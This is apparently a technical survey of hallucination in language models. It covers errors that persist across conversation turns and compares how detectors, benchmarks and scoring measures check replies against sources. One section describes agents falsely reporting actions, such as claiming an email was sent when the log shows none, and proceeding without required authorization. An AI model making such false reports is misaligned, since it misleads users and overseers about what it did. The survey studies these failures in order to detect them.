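Web search helped models cite real sources more than it helped them describe those sources accurately. On research questions, the share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6 to 7.0 percent for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1 to 6.4 percent for GPT-5.2 thinking. The share of claims that the cited source did not support fell from 83.9 to 29.5 percent for Opus, but only from 73.8 to 51.6 percent for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues note that the judge could open PDFs from the search results but the models could not, and that Claude cited encyclopedias much more often while GPT cited more research papers.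 Some of the gap between the two models may therefore reflect how easy their sources were to read rather than how carefully they read them.

Search did not always help, and it slightly raised GPT-5.2's hallucination rate in law and Opus's in programming. Longer reasoning also had mixed effects. In law, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4 percent with no reasoning to 25.7 percent at the highest setting, but it was higher at medium effort than at low. Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45 percent at every setting. Models that reasoned more wrote more detailed answers with more citations, which gave them more opportunities for error.

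The judge's verdicts are fairly reliable, though the evidence comes from a small sample. Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten research answers. The judge's verdicts matched their consensus on 97.0 percent of references and 87.9 percent of content, while the students agreed with each other on 93.5 percent and 92.5 percent, respectively.

Fan and colleagues also used 350 short questions to find out when models decline to answer. Models declined more often when asked about invented artworks and papers than about real but obscure ones. The researchers suggest that a model has seen traces of the obscure item, enough to prompt a guess, but nothing about the invented one.

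Every HalluHard question after the first depends on a conversation, but the benchmark does not check the answers against that conversation. If the user's follow-up concerned a tenant in California and the model applied a correctly cited New York statute, the claim would pass. If the model said in the third turn that it had recommended the opposite of its actual earlier advice, the benchmark would not check for the discrepancy. The benchmark measures whether cited sources support a model's claims, so evaluating whether the model also keeps track of the conversation requires a second test.

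### Errors that persist across turns

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose in later turns. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes, which remain in the input for every later answer. They counted how many of the incorrect references in a model's first research answer reappeared later. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of 166, or about 20 percent, and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256, or about 4 percent. The rates for the other five configurations were between these two or just below the lower one.

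This is direct evidence that errors persist, but it explains little of the rise. Opus 4.5 repeated so few references that most of its later errors must have been new. Some could still depend on earlier mistakes that the count misses, such as when a model cites a new paper to defend an old false claim. Another possible cause is that the follow-up questions became more specialised. The change in questions clearly mattered in programming, where rates fell over the conversation. Fan and colleagues explain that these requests narrowed from building something broad to fixing one function. A firmer test would be to replace a wrong first answer with a correct one, keep the later questions the same and check whether the later answers improve.

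Work on images supports the same conclusion, with similar limits. In *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an automated examiner to question models about a picture. The examiner invents a situation, such as a visually impaired person looking for the restroom, and chooses each question based on the earlier answers. Some questions return to the same object to check whether the model's answers stay consistent. Others ask about things that are not in the picture, such as what a man is using to eat a cake when the picture shows no man.

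On one measure, hallucination rates were 5 to 23 percentage points higher in the interviews than when models wrote a caption or answered a less structured series of questions. Li and colleagues report that models reinforced their earlier unsupported claims and had most trouble with questions they should have rejected. The increase can't be attributed to dialogue history alone, because the interviews also contain trick questions and a caption request does not. But a trick question that works has a lasting effect, because the model's answer becomes part of the conversation. Once a model has described the man's fork, for example, the next question can be about the fork's colour.

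### False reports of actions and tool results

When a model can send messages, edit files or search, the conversation also includes a log of what the model did and what the tools returned. The truth of a statement may depend on that log. Liu and colleagues give the example of an agent that claims to see an object in a dark or closed room. The truth of the claim depends on whether the agent has picked up a lamp or opened the door.

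In MIRAGE-Bench, a 2025 benchmark for agents, Liu and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean actions that are unfaithful or inappropriate given the task instructions, the agent's action history or what the agent can observe of its environment. They freeze the agent's situation at a decision point so that every model faces the same history. An agent that continues as though a failed login had succeeded is acting against its history, even if it never states that the login worked.

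In a chat, the model usually does state it. Suppose the summary of the hotel trip ended with a remark about the weather or about sending the summary to the friend. The table compares possible remarks with what the log might contain.

| Log | Model's statement | Verdict against the log |
|---|---|---|
| No email | "I have emailed this to your friend" | Contradicted |
| Email failed with an error | "I have emailed this to your friend" | Contradicted |
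| Forecast of rain | "The forecast is dry" | Contradicted |
| Forecast of rain, but the day turns out dry | "The forecast is for rain" | Supported |
| No forecast request | "I checked, and the forecast is for rain" | Checking contradicted, forecast absent |

The first row depends on the source being complete. That assumption worked badly for the museum notice but suits a log much better, because software can record every action a model takes. If no email appears in a complete log, the model did not send one. If some tools leave no record, the right verdict is "unknown", and the checker should look in the outbox instead.

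The last row contains two claims, and a checker who looks up the weather will test only one of them. If rain is on the way, the reply passes a factual check but still misleads the user about where the claim came from. In the fourth row, the reply fails a factual check because the forecaster was wrong, even though the model reported the tool's result accurately.

A model can take an unauthorised action without making a false report. In one task by Ye and colleagues, a pharmaceutical company has formal conditions for quarantining a batch, such as a signed order. The user later presents only a screenshot and an unsigned draft, and asks for a list of quarantine actions. A model that supplies the list ignores the conditions, and Liu and colleagues would probably class this as a failure to follow instructions. If the model adds that the signed order has arrived, it also contradicts the record.

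## How a detector checks a response against its condition

Comparing a reply with a source takes seven steps: choose the reference, pick out the sentences that need support, split them into claims, make each claim stand alone, find the relevant passage, decide how the passage relates to the claim, and combine the verdicts. Some programs do these steps one at a time. Others give the source and the reply to a single model, which can make the same mistakes but leaves no record of the step at which they happened.

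Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, describe a step-by-step detector and illustrate it with a customer's question about a free trial. The retrieved text has four sentences, in substance:

1. Only the free-trial plan qualifies for a promotional extension.
2. Only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity first.
3. The trial lasts 14 days.
4. Eligible users can ask for one extension of seven days.

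The chatbot's answer makes five claims: the policy covers all users, nobody needs to verify anything, the trial lasts 14 days, verified new users can extend it once by seven days, and the trial includes priority email support. The text contradicts the claims about all users and verification. It supports the claims about the trial's length and the extension, and doesn't mention email support.

### Choosing the reference and the sentences to check

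Yu and colleagues use the retrieved text as the only reference, because subscription terms change and a model's memory of them may be out of date.

The reference is harder to assemble for a coding assistant. *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark made from real software fixes with small errors inserted. A correct fix often calls a function defined in another file, and the call looks invented if the detector receives only the edited file. The benchmark therefore includes those definitions, along with documentation for outside libraries. The detector also needs the user's request, because valid code can add a feature the user didn't ask for.

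Once the reference is fixed, the detector has to leave out sentences that the reference could never support. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which studies reviews of scientific papers, excludes opinions, such as a judgement that the work isn't novel enough. It counts a claim in a review as hallucinated if the reviewed paper contradicts or doesn't support it.

Excluding opinions can greatly lower the share of sentences a detector flags. Suppose a review of ten sentences contains six opinions and four statements about the paper's contents, one of them false. Few papers describe their own contribution as incremental, so a detector that checks all ten sentences will probably flag the six opinions as unsupported along with the false statement, or 70 percent of the review. A detector that checks only the four statements about the paper's contents will flag one of them, or 25 percent.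 As in conversation, though, an opinion can contain a checkable fact, such as the figure in "The improvement is a disappointing 0.3 points".

To make the benchmark, Lin and colleagues had a language model insert errors into human-written reviews. Four general-purpose verifiers labelled only 51 to 52 percent of whole reviews correctly, about the same as guessing. GPT-5.2 reached 58 percent, catching 89 percent of the altered reviews but also flagging most of the unaltered ones. On single sentences it was right 80 percent of the time. A smaller model, Qwen3-32B, reached 90 percent on reviews and 94 percent on sentences after training on this kind of data.

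Real reviews contain far fewer errors. Lin and colleagues annotated 1,161 of them and found 20 hallucinations. The trained Qwen model detected all 20, with a false-positive rate of 22.1 percent. If that rate applies to reviews, the model also raised about 250 false alarms, so only about one flag in fourteen was correct.

Some false alarms occurred when reviewers quoted an exaggerated claim from the paper. The sentence "The authors claim that their method works in every language" can accurately report an unjustified claim. A detector that drops the words "the authors claim" will check whether the method works in every language, when it should check whether the paper claims that it does.

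### Splitting sentences and making claims stand alone

Detectors split a sentence into claims mainly because a sentence can be mostly right but still contain an error. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, give the example of a summary sentence saying that some airlines regard weather and labour problems as beyond their control, but experts disagree. It makes four claims, since the airlines' view and the experts' disagreement each apply to both weather and labour. In the source, the expert accepts the airlines' excuse about weather and rejects only the one about labour. The source therefore supports three of the claims but not the claim that experts disagree about weather, which a detector may miss if it judges the sentence as a whole.

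Splitting a reply into claims can introduce errors. If the program drops a "not", a date or a "probably", it checks a claim the reply didn't make. Yu and colleagues tell the splitting model to keep such words and don't show it the source, so that the source can't influence its wording. Splitting can also hide a false impression that arises only when two accurate statements appear together.

Evidence is mixed on whether splitting a response into claims improves accuracy. In tests by Tang and colleagues, splitting changed GPT-4's balanced accuracy by 0.3 percentage points and lowered their own best model's by 1.4, while increasing the cost two to four times. Tamber and colleagues found that AlignScore, a small checking model, averaged 65 percent on separate claims and 58 percent on whole summaries. GPT-4o scored 73 percent on separate claims and 77 percent on whole summaries, though the prompts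 also differed.

Splitting helps more with locating an error than with detecting that there is one. Yu and colleagues compared their full program with a single prompt that asked the same model, GPT-4o mini, to mark the unsupported words directly. In deciding whether an answer contained a hallucination, the full program had an F1 score of 0.776 and the single prompt 0.727. In marking the right words, the scores were 0.404 and 0.081.

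Each claim then has to make sense on its own, as in the "according to" test. In "It lasts seven days", "it" could mean the trial or the extension, and the wrong choice turns a supported claim into a contradicted one. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite claims from seven datasets to make sense on their own. It changed between 11 and 57 percent of the claims, depending on the dataset, but accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. They suggest that models can often guess the missing context, particularly when the passage and the claim are clearly about the same thing. They still expect rewriting to matter when a program uses the claim as a search query, since "It lasts seven days" could match many unrelated passages.

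### Finding the relevant passage

Early detectors gave an entailment model the whole document and the whole summary at once. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) showed that this worked badly because most entailment models had learned from pairs of single sentences. In one example, the model gave a 91 percent probability that the document supported a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the document supported the last sentence. When the model compared each summary sentence with each document sentence instead, the last summary sentence's highest score was only 0.04. Across six datasets, switching from whole texts to sentence pairs raised the balanced accuracy of one version of the detector from 56 to 70 percent.

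A detector that checks a claim against small pieces of a text can miss evidence that is spread across several of them. Yu and colleagues' program first checks each claim against overlapping pieces, which contain two sentences each in the free-trial example. The claim about the extension depends on sentences 1, 2 and 4, so no single piece is enough to support it. The program then checks every claim again against the full text, where it finds the support for this one.

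In the experiments, the pieces were 25 sentences long and overlapped by 10. Shortening them to 15 sentences, with the same overlap, lowered the F1 score from 0.840 to 0.743. With the second check, the detector caught 72 percent of hallucinated answers on one dataset, up from 66 percent. On the other, it caught more of them but also raised more false alarms, so the F1 score didn't change.

When the source is too long to read in full, the detector searches it, and a claim will look unsupported if the search misses the right passage. Lin and colleagues used a keyword search over each paper. They suggest that missing evidence may explain why asking a judge to reason step by step gave worse results than showing it a few examples. Some claims can't be checked from an extract. If a reviewer complains that a paper omits a comparison with an earlier method, for example, the detector has to look through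 the whole paper.

### Supported, contradicted or absent

The detector then compares each claim with the evidence. Yu and colleagues' program uses three labels and returns the sentences that support or contradict the claim. Tang and colleagues use two, supported and unsupported, because contradictions were rare in their data. Two labels are enough for a summary that must not add anything, but if the model may add background, the detector has to separate contradicted claims, which it should reject, from absent ones, which it should check elsewhere.

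The two kinds of failure are difficult to separate. On one dataset, Yu and colleagues' program scored 0.845 for finding answers with any hallucination but only 0.496 for finding those with a contradiction.

A detector that treats everything absent as wrong will flag correct code fixes, because a fix consists of new lines that the existing project doesn't contain. On the code benchmark of Kovács and colleagues, where half the answers had errors, a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck flagged essentially every answer, so it caught all the faulty ones but only half of its flags were right. Large language models used as judges also marked correct new code as unsupported instead of checking whether it followed from the request and the project.

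### Combining the verdicts

Suppose the chatbot with the museum notice replies that the museum opens at 10, is closed on Mondays and closes at 6. The notice supports the first two claims but doesn't give a closing time. A detector scores the support for these claims at 0.96, 0.91 and 0.08, and a reply needs at least 0.5 to pass.

$$\text{mean}=\frac{0.96+0.91+0.08}{3}=0.65 \qquad\qquad \text{minimum}=0.08$$

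The reply passes if the detector uses the mean score and fails if it uses the minimum. The mean is more lenient with longer replies. If the chatbot adds seven supported claims that each score 0.95, the mean rises to 0.86, although the reply still contains the invented closing time.

Laban and colleagues' simpler version of SummaC takes the highest score each summary sentence gets from any document sentence, then averages these scores. In their example, the sentences score 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the summary gets 0.67 despite its unsupported sentence. They chose a separate pass mark for each dataset instead of always using 0.5. A pass mark of 0.7 would flag this summary, but not the museum reply with ten claims.

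Using the minimum score has the opposite weakness, because one mistake by the detector can fail a good reply. If a detector wrongly rejects 2 percent of supported claims, independently of each other, it will reject about 33 percent of replies made up of twenty supported claims. Lowering the score each claim needs to pass reduces these false alarms but lets more invented claims through.

The minimum suits a chatbot that must not send any unsupported claim, while the share of supported claims is more informative for someone comparing two long reports. Yu and colleagues use a strict rule close to the minimum. They label an answer contradicted if any of its claims is contradicted, and baseless if none is contradicted but at least one is absent. The free-trial answer is therefore labelled contradicted.

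### Entailment models

SummaC, AlignScore and MiniCheck take only the source and the text to be checked as input. They don't receive the user's question, so they can't check a reply of "Yes" unless another program first expands it into a full sentence. They also can't detect whether a reply supported by the source answers the question.

SummaC reused existing entailment models. Its simpler version uses only the highest score for each summary sentence, while a second version combines all the scores using 50 learned weights. On Laban and colleagues' benchmark, the simpler version reached 72.1 percent balanced accuracy and the second reached 74.4 percent. AlignScore (2023) trained one model on 4.7 million examples from several related tasks and compared larger pieces of text.

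Tang and colleagues trained MiniCheck partly on examples that GPT-4 had written to be difficult. In some of them, a claim follows only from two sentences together. Removing one of those sentences leaves a nearly identical document that no longer supports the claim, so the model has to learn to check every part of the claim. MiniCheck gives each claim a score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for counting the claim as supported.

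On the ten datasets that Tang and colleagues assembled, the best MiniCheck model averaged 74.7 percent, close to GPT-4's 75.3. AlignScore scored 70.4. The simpler version of SummaC scored 67.9 and the more elaborate one 62.1, so the elaborate version's advantage on news summaries didn't carry over. Running MiniCheck on the test set cost 24 cents, compared with 107 dollars for GPT-4. The difference in cost matters because a biography of 110 to 150 words can require 130 to 205 checks if the program compares each claim with five documents.

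These results are now mainly of historical interest, and researchers have tried other ways of comparing two texts. In *Graph Alignment Topology as an Inductive Bias for Grounding Detection*, Landes, Herur and colleagues (2026) convert the reference and the reply into diagrams of who did what to whom, link the matching parts and train a classifier on the result. This method needs neither the question nor a language model as judge, but they trained a separate classifier for each dataset.

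### Span labellers and RAGTruth

A span labeller reads the source, the question and the reply together and marks the unsupported words. To train one, researchers need many replies in which people have marked such words. The usual collection is RAGTruth (2024), which has nearly 18,000 replies from six 2023 models. The models' tasks were answering questions from retrieved passages, summarising articles and describing businesses from structured data. About 35 percent of the 2,700 test replies contain a hallucination, with rates from 9 percent for GPT-4 to 56 percent for Mistral 7B.

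The table gives F1 scores on RAGTruth for deciding whether a reply contains a hallucination. Kovács and colleagues collected the older figures from other papers, so the test conditions may differ slightly.

| Detector | Year | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RAG-HAT, 8 billion parameters | 2024 | 83.9 |
| LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B | 2026 | 81.8 |
| LettuceDetect-large | 2025 | 79.2 |
| Llama 2 13B trained on RAGTruth | 2024 | 78.7 |
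| GPT-4 with a prompt | 2024 | 63.4 |

Progress on this test has been slow, and the 2024 system still leads. Finding the exact hallucinated words is much harder than detecting that a reply contains a hallucination. LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B scores 81.8 at classifying whole replies but only 57.4 at marking the hallucinated text.

The original annotators also missed many hallucinated spans. When other researchers relabelled 408 of the test replies, the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. On the new labels, an earlier LettuceDetect model was right about 92 percent of the replies it flagged but caught only 23 percent of the hallucinated ones. It was trained on the original labels, so it may have learned to miss the same kinds of hallucination.

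A span labeller's accuracy also depends on the kind of text it was trained on. On code, LettuceDetect-large scored 0.17 for marking the right text, and the best prompted judge scored 0.22. Kovács and colleagues trained a new model on code with inserted errors, and it scored 0.60. In one example, they replaced a real function's name with the invented `set_active_device` and labelled only that name. The test errors were inserted the same way, so the model may do worse on mistakes that coding assistants make on their own.

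Xu and colleagues' detector marks an error and writes a correction in the same pass. The correction is useful to an editor, but it is also generated text and needs checking against the source.

### LLM judges and FaithJudge

An LLM judge needs the source, the user's request, the reply and a prompt that explains what counts as a hallucination. It needs no training data, and it can apply a different rule when the prompt changes. But small changes in wording can also change its verdicts a lot, as the tests of the FACTS Grounding judges showed.

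A detector's results also depend on the model it uses. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7 throughout their program, the program caught 98 to 99 percent of hallucinated answers on both datasets, up from 72 and 92 percent. But the share of its flags that were correct fell on both datasets, from 78 to 66 percent on the larger one.

FaithJudge, a method that Tamber and colleagues tested on FaithBench, gives the judge other replies to the same source, with human annotations of their errors. The annotations show which details earlier models got wrong and how strictly people marked them. With more annotated replies, the judge caught more hallucinations and raised only slightly more false alarms. On RAGTruth, with o3-mini as the judge, the method raised balanced accuracy from 75 to 85 percent for descriptions of structured data, from 82 to 85 for answers to questions and from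 80 to 85 for summaries.

FaithJudge therefore suits a company that tests every new model on the same annotated articles, but not a live chatbot, which receives documents that nobody has annotated.

The Vectara leaderboard also uses fixed articles, but it scores summaries with a trained detector called HHEM instead of an LLM judge. Each model summarises more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, according to Vectara's *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard*. Vectara prompts the model to use only the passage and not to infer anything. HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published hallucination rate excludes articles that the model declined to summarise, so Vectara also publishes the share of articles each model did summarise.

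At this version's launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3 percent. The newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6 percent. These figures aren't comparable with those from the older leaderboard, which used 1,000 easier articles.

Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work at Vectara, compared the older leaderboard's ranking of ten models with human judgments on FaithBench. The leaderboard put 16 of the 45 pairs of models in the wrong order, while FaithJudge misordered six. FaithJudge had an advantage because it was given annotated summaries of the same articles.

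### Detectors that never read the source

Some detectors look for signs of uncertainty in the model instead of comparing the reply with a source. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, is the best known. The program asks the model the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning, so "6 pm" and "six in the evening" count as one answer. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group *k*, the entropy is

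$$H=-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Suppose the museum notice doesn't give a closing time and someone asks a chatbot ten times when the museum shuts. If it answers 5 o'clock four times, 6 o'clock three times and 7 o'clock three times, the entropy is about 1.09. The disagreement suggests that the chatbot is guessing. If all ten answers are the same, the entropy is zero.

The model reads any supplied document before it answers, but the detector compares only the answers with one another, so it misses mistakes that the model makes every time. One model mistook Manny Trillo's 1,780 games for hits. If it misreads the column heading the same way in all ten attempts, the entropy is zero and the detector passes the answer. Checking the number against the table would expose the error.

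Yu and colleagues tested a related method, SelfCheckGPT, on two relabelled versions of RAGTruth. The method generated ten alternative answers from the same source and question, then checked whether each supported the original answer. It caught only 14 and 17 percent of the hallucinated answers, although at least 84 percent of its flags were right. The low detection rate is consistent with many errors being repeated in the alternatives, but the test doesn't isolate that cause. The threshold also contributed, since the method flags an answer only if most of the alternatives fail to support it.

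Disagreement can also be harmless, since ten good summaries of a long article may mention different details without any of them being wrong. Semantic entropy is better suited to short questions with no source text, where there may be nothing convenient to check the answer against. It requires access to the model that wrote the reply and takes five to ten times as much computation as generating a single answer.

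### Grounding Probes

Other detectors use a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Earlier versions used the hidden states of the model that wrote the reply, so they can't be used with models whose developers keep these numbers private, and each new model requires a new detector.

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, avoid this by using a second model as an observer. The observer reads the source, the question and the finished reply but writes nothing. The program takes the hidden states from a layer near the middle of the observer, averages them over the words of the reply and gets a single list of numbers, **h**. A simple classifier then estimates the probability that the reply contains a hallucination:

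$$P(\text{hallucinated})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b)}}$$

The weights **w** and the constant *b* come from training on 15,090 labelled RAGTruth replies. The average excludes the source's words because they are the same whether or not the reply is faithful.

The probes scored 0.879 to 0.894 AUROC on the RAGTruth test set across four observers. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated reply a higher risk score than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing gives 0.5. LettuceDetect-large scored 0.864, and averaging its score with that of the best probe gave 0.924. A small MiniCheck model scored 0.663, no better than ranking the replies by length (0.664).

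When Rathmayr and colleagues asked the same observers directly whether a reply contained anything unsupported, the answers scored only 0.418 to 0.728. The hidden states therefore seem to contain information that the models don't use well when answering. But the researchers tried only one prompt, and one observer did worse than chance with it, so a better prompt might narrow the gap.

The results have several other limits:

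- They come mostly from one benchmark, in English, with replies from models of 2023. On a second collection, without further training, the probes scored 0.837 to 0.943 for questions but 0.643 to 0.704 for summaries.
- The test mixes models that hallucinate often with models that seldom do, which makes ranking the replies easier. Scored separately for each model and then averaged, the best probe falls from 0.894 to 0.857.
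- A good ranking doesn't guarantee good decisions. At the standard pass mark, the best probe's F1 score was 0.763, below LettuceDetect-large's 0.792. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which hallucinated in about 10 percent of their replies, it was about 0.40.
- Each probe works with one observer, at the same numerical precision as in training.
- A probe gives one score for the whole reply, without showing which claim is wrong or which passage contradicts it.

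For a chatbot, a probe could be a fast first check, since the smallest observer took about 60 milliseconds per reply. A person who has to correct the reply would still need a detector that identifies the claim and the evidence.

### What a detector needs for each kind of input

A detector built for documents won't work on other inputs unless it also receives the material that determines the right verdict.

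| Condition | What the detector must receive | What it tests | What it does with absent claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | The whole document, the instruction and the reply | Whether each claim follows from the document | Fails them, unless the instruction allows outside information |
| Retrieved passages | The question, all the passages with their sources and dates, and the reply | Whether the passages support each claim, whether any conflict with it, and whether they can answer the question | Fails them if the model may use only the passages, and otherwise checks them elsewhere |
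| Bare question | The question, the reply and a dated outside reference | Whether the claims and the question's premises are true, and whether the reply answers the question | Marks them unknown, unless the evaluator treats the reference as complete |
| Instruction | The instruction, the reply, any material it refers to and a log of actions | Whether the reply meets each requirement, and whether it reports its own actions truthfully | Fails them under "use only this", checks them elsewhere under "add background", and ignores invented events in fiction |
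| Dialogue | Every turn with its speaker, plus documents, tool results and logs | Whether each claim agrees with the source that currently settles the matter | Doesn't accept the model's earlier replies as support, and treats an action missing from a complete log as not done |

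## What detector scores measure

MiniCheck, the small detector that Tang and colleagues trained, nearly matched GPT-4 on the ten datasets they assembled. But on RAGTruth, a small version of it ranked replies no better than sorting them by length did. The two results are compatible because the tests contained different replies and used different measures, but either result alone would mislead a reader about how good the detector is.

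Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, therefore treat a score as a property of a detector and a benchmark together. They write the score of detector *d* on benchmark *B* as

$$S(d;B)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,E,\ell)\sim D_B}\left[\mu_B(\hat{\ell},\ell)\right],\qquad \hat{\ell}=\Pi_{B\leftarrow d}\big(d(x,y,E)\big)$$

The benchmark supplies examples from a distribution $D_B$. Each example has an input *x*, a reply *y*, the evidence *E* available for checking and the correct label $\ell$. The detector processes the input, reply and evidence, and a conversion step, $\Pi$, turns its output into the kind of label the benchmark uses. The measure $\mu_B$ then compares this label with the correct one, and the score is the average over the examples. (The formula fits accuracy better than F1 or AUROC, which researchers calculate from the whole set of examples at once.)

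Only *d* belongs to the detector. The conversion step can also change the score a lot. If a detector gives each reply a number between 0 and 1, someone has to choose a pass mark. If it marks suspect words and the benchmark requires one verdict per reply, someone has to decide whether a single marked word is enough to fail the reply. A verdict on a whole reply can't be converted into marked words without a further method, because it doesn't show which words are wrong.

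Belikova and Rykov compare benchmarks by where the errors come from (provenance), which kinds of error the labels distinguish (typology) and the unit that annotators judge (granularity).

### Where the errors come from and how they are labelled

For a natural benchmark such as RAGTruth, researchers collect replies that models wrote in the normal course of a task, and annotators then look for errors. For a synthetic one, researchers create the errors or the misleading evidence themselves, as Ming and colleagues did for *FaithEval*. Some benchmarks, such as PsiloQA, fall in between. Models produced the mistakes in PsiloQA themselves, but researchers induced them by withholding the text needed to answer each question.

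Constructed errors let researchers cover rare faults and balance the classes. But a detector may learn to recognise traces of the construction, and the class balance affects its score. Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of hallucinated replies and wrongly flags 10 percent of sound ones. If half of 1,000 replies are hallucinated, it raises 400 correct flags and 50 false ones, for an F1 score of 0.84. If only 50 of the 1,000 are hallucinated, it raises 40 correct flags and 95 false ones, and its F1 score falls to 0.43. The detector distinguishes hallucinated from sound replies equally well in both cases. Its AUROC would also be the same, because AUROC is calculated by comparing one hallucinated reply with one sound reply at a time, so it does not show that most of the flags in the second case are false.

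A score can also hide which kinds of hallucination a detector catches, because many benchmarks have only two labels, hallucinated and not hallucinated. If such a benchmark contains 50 contradictions and 50 unsupported additions, a detector that catches every contradiction and no additions gets the same score as one that does the reverse. RAGTruth's annotators used four labels, which separate conflicts with the source from baseless information and obvious cases from subtle ones. But labels with similar meanings don't always match across benchmarks. Whether something counts as "baseless information" in RAGTruth depends only on the supplied text, whereas FaithBench has a separate label for additions that are true.

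### Where a hallucination begins and ends

Even when annotators agree that a reply contains an error, they may mark different words. Suppose a chatbot is given a museum notice with no closing time and replies that the museum "opens at 10 and closes at 6". One annotator might mark only "6" and another "closes at 6". The usual strict measure, exact-span F1, gives credit only when the detector and the annotator mark identical words. Character F1 gives partial credit for overlap.

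Belikova and Rykov propose a third measure, Span Coverage F1, which accepts a marking that lies inside a longer annotated span:

$$\text{Span Coverage F1}=\frac{2\,P_{\text{cov}}\,R_{\text{cov}}}{P_{\text{cov}}+R_{\text{cov}}}$$

$P_{\text{cov}}$ is the share of the detector's spans that lie entirely within an annotated span, and $R_{\text{cov}}$ is the share of annotated spans that contain at least one of the detector's spans. The table applies the three measures to the closing time.

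| Detector marks | Annotator marks | Exact-span F1 | Character F1 | Span Coverage F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "6" | "6" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "6" | "closes at 6" | 0 | 0.17 | 1 |
| "closes at 6" | "6" | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |

Belikova and Rykov used 154 English examples from Mu-SHROOM, a dataset that keeps each annotator's markings separate. The examples have 1,665 sets of markings, or about eleven each. In 22 percent of the 6,280 pairs where both annotators marked something but not the same thing, one annotator's spans were inside the other's.

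Belikova and Rykov used human annotators in place of a detector, scoring each annotator's markings against those of the others. They used two references: the characters that a majority of the other annotators had marked, and the characters that at least one of them had marked (the union). The last column of the table gives the result of a separate test, in which an imaginary detector marks a single character in each annotated span.

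| Measure | Majority reference | Union reference | One character per span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-span F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 | 0.057 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 | 1.000 |

Scoring the same markings against the union instead of the majority's region cut the exact-span score by three quarters and nearly doubled the coverage score. Much of the rise in coverage follows from the definition, since any span that fits inside the majority's region also fits inside the union. If one detector marks short phrases and another marks whole clauses, the choice of measure could still determine which looks better.

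Human annotators average 0.288 on exact spans in this dataset when each is judged against the majority of the others, so a detector that scores 0.3 would match the majority about as well as a person does.

The last column shows an obvious weakness of Span Coverage F1, which gives the imaginary detector a perfect score even though it covers only 3.1 percent of the annotated characters. Belikova and Rykov recommend using the measure alongside one that is sensitive to overlap, such as character F1.

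### When the labels follow the wrong rule

Many tests of detectors use questions with short answer keys. A model answers the questions, an automatic method labels each answer by comparing it with the key, and the detector is scored on how well it predicts those labels. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, by Valjakka and colleagues, examines the effect of labelling answers by whether the key supports them when the benchmark is meant to measure whether they are true.

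They define the two rules formally. Let *a* be an answer, *R* the key and *c* a claim in the answer. Each formula gives 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise:

$$y_{\text{faith}}(a,R)=\mathbf{1}\big[\exists\, c\in \text{claims}(a): R\nvDash c\big]$$

$$y_{\text{fact}}(a,R)=\mathbf{1}\big[\exists\, c\in \text{claims}(a): R\vDash\neg c\ \lor\ (\text{verifiable}(c)\land\neg\text{true}(c))\big]$$

Under the faithfulness rule, an answer is a hallucination if it contains even one claim that the key doesn't support. Under the factual rule, it is a hallucination only if it contains a claim that contradicts the key or a specific, checkable claim that is false.

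| Answer | Faithfulness rule | Factual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | Sound | Sound |
| Melbourne, the capital of Victoria | Hallucination | Sound |
| Melbourne, the capital of Queensland | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Sydney | Hallucination | Hallucination |

The rules disagree only in the second row, but chatbots write answers like that all the time.

Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions from three common datasets and had three small open models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) answer each one. A human annotator labelled all 900 answers under the factual rule and could look things up when the key didn't settle a claim. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of them. The two agreed on 90.3 percent, which corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of 0.808. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.)

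Seven LLM judges then labelled the same answers. One prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the key contradicts or does not support. Another used the factual rule and specified that "absent from reference" does not mean "contradicted by reference". The table gives each judge's agreement with the first annotator on Llama-3-8B's answers. That annotator judged 166 of these answers sound.

| Judge | Kappa, faithfulness prompt | Kappa, factual prompt | Sound answers flagged, faithfulness prompt | Sound answers flagged, factual prompt |
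|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306 | 0.779 | 110 | 20 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.530 | 0.756 | 70 | 15 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.536 | 0.655 | 58 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.712 | 0.764 | 27 | 17 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.567 | 0.591 | 52 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.313 | 0.483 | 96 | 42 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.370 | 0.303 | 59 | 13 |

GPT-5.4 changed the most between prompts. With the faithfulness prompt, it flagged 297 of 300 answers from Mistral-7B, and its kappa was 0.021. Its kappa rose to 0.619 with the factual prompt.

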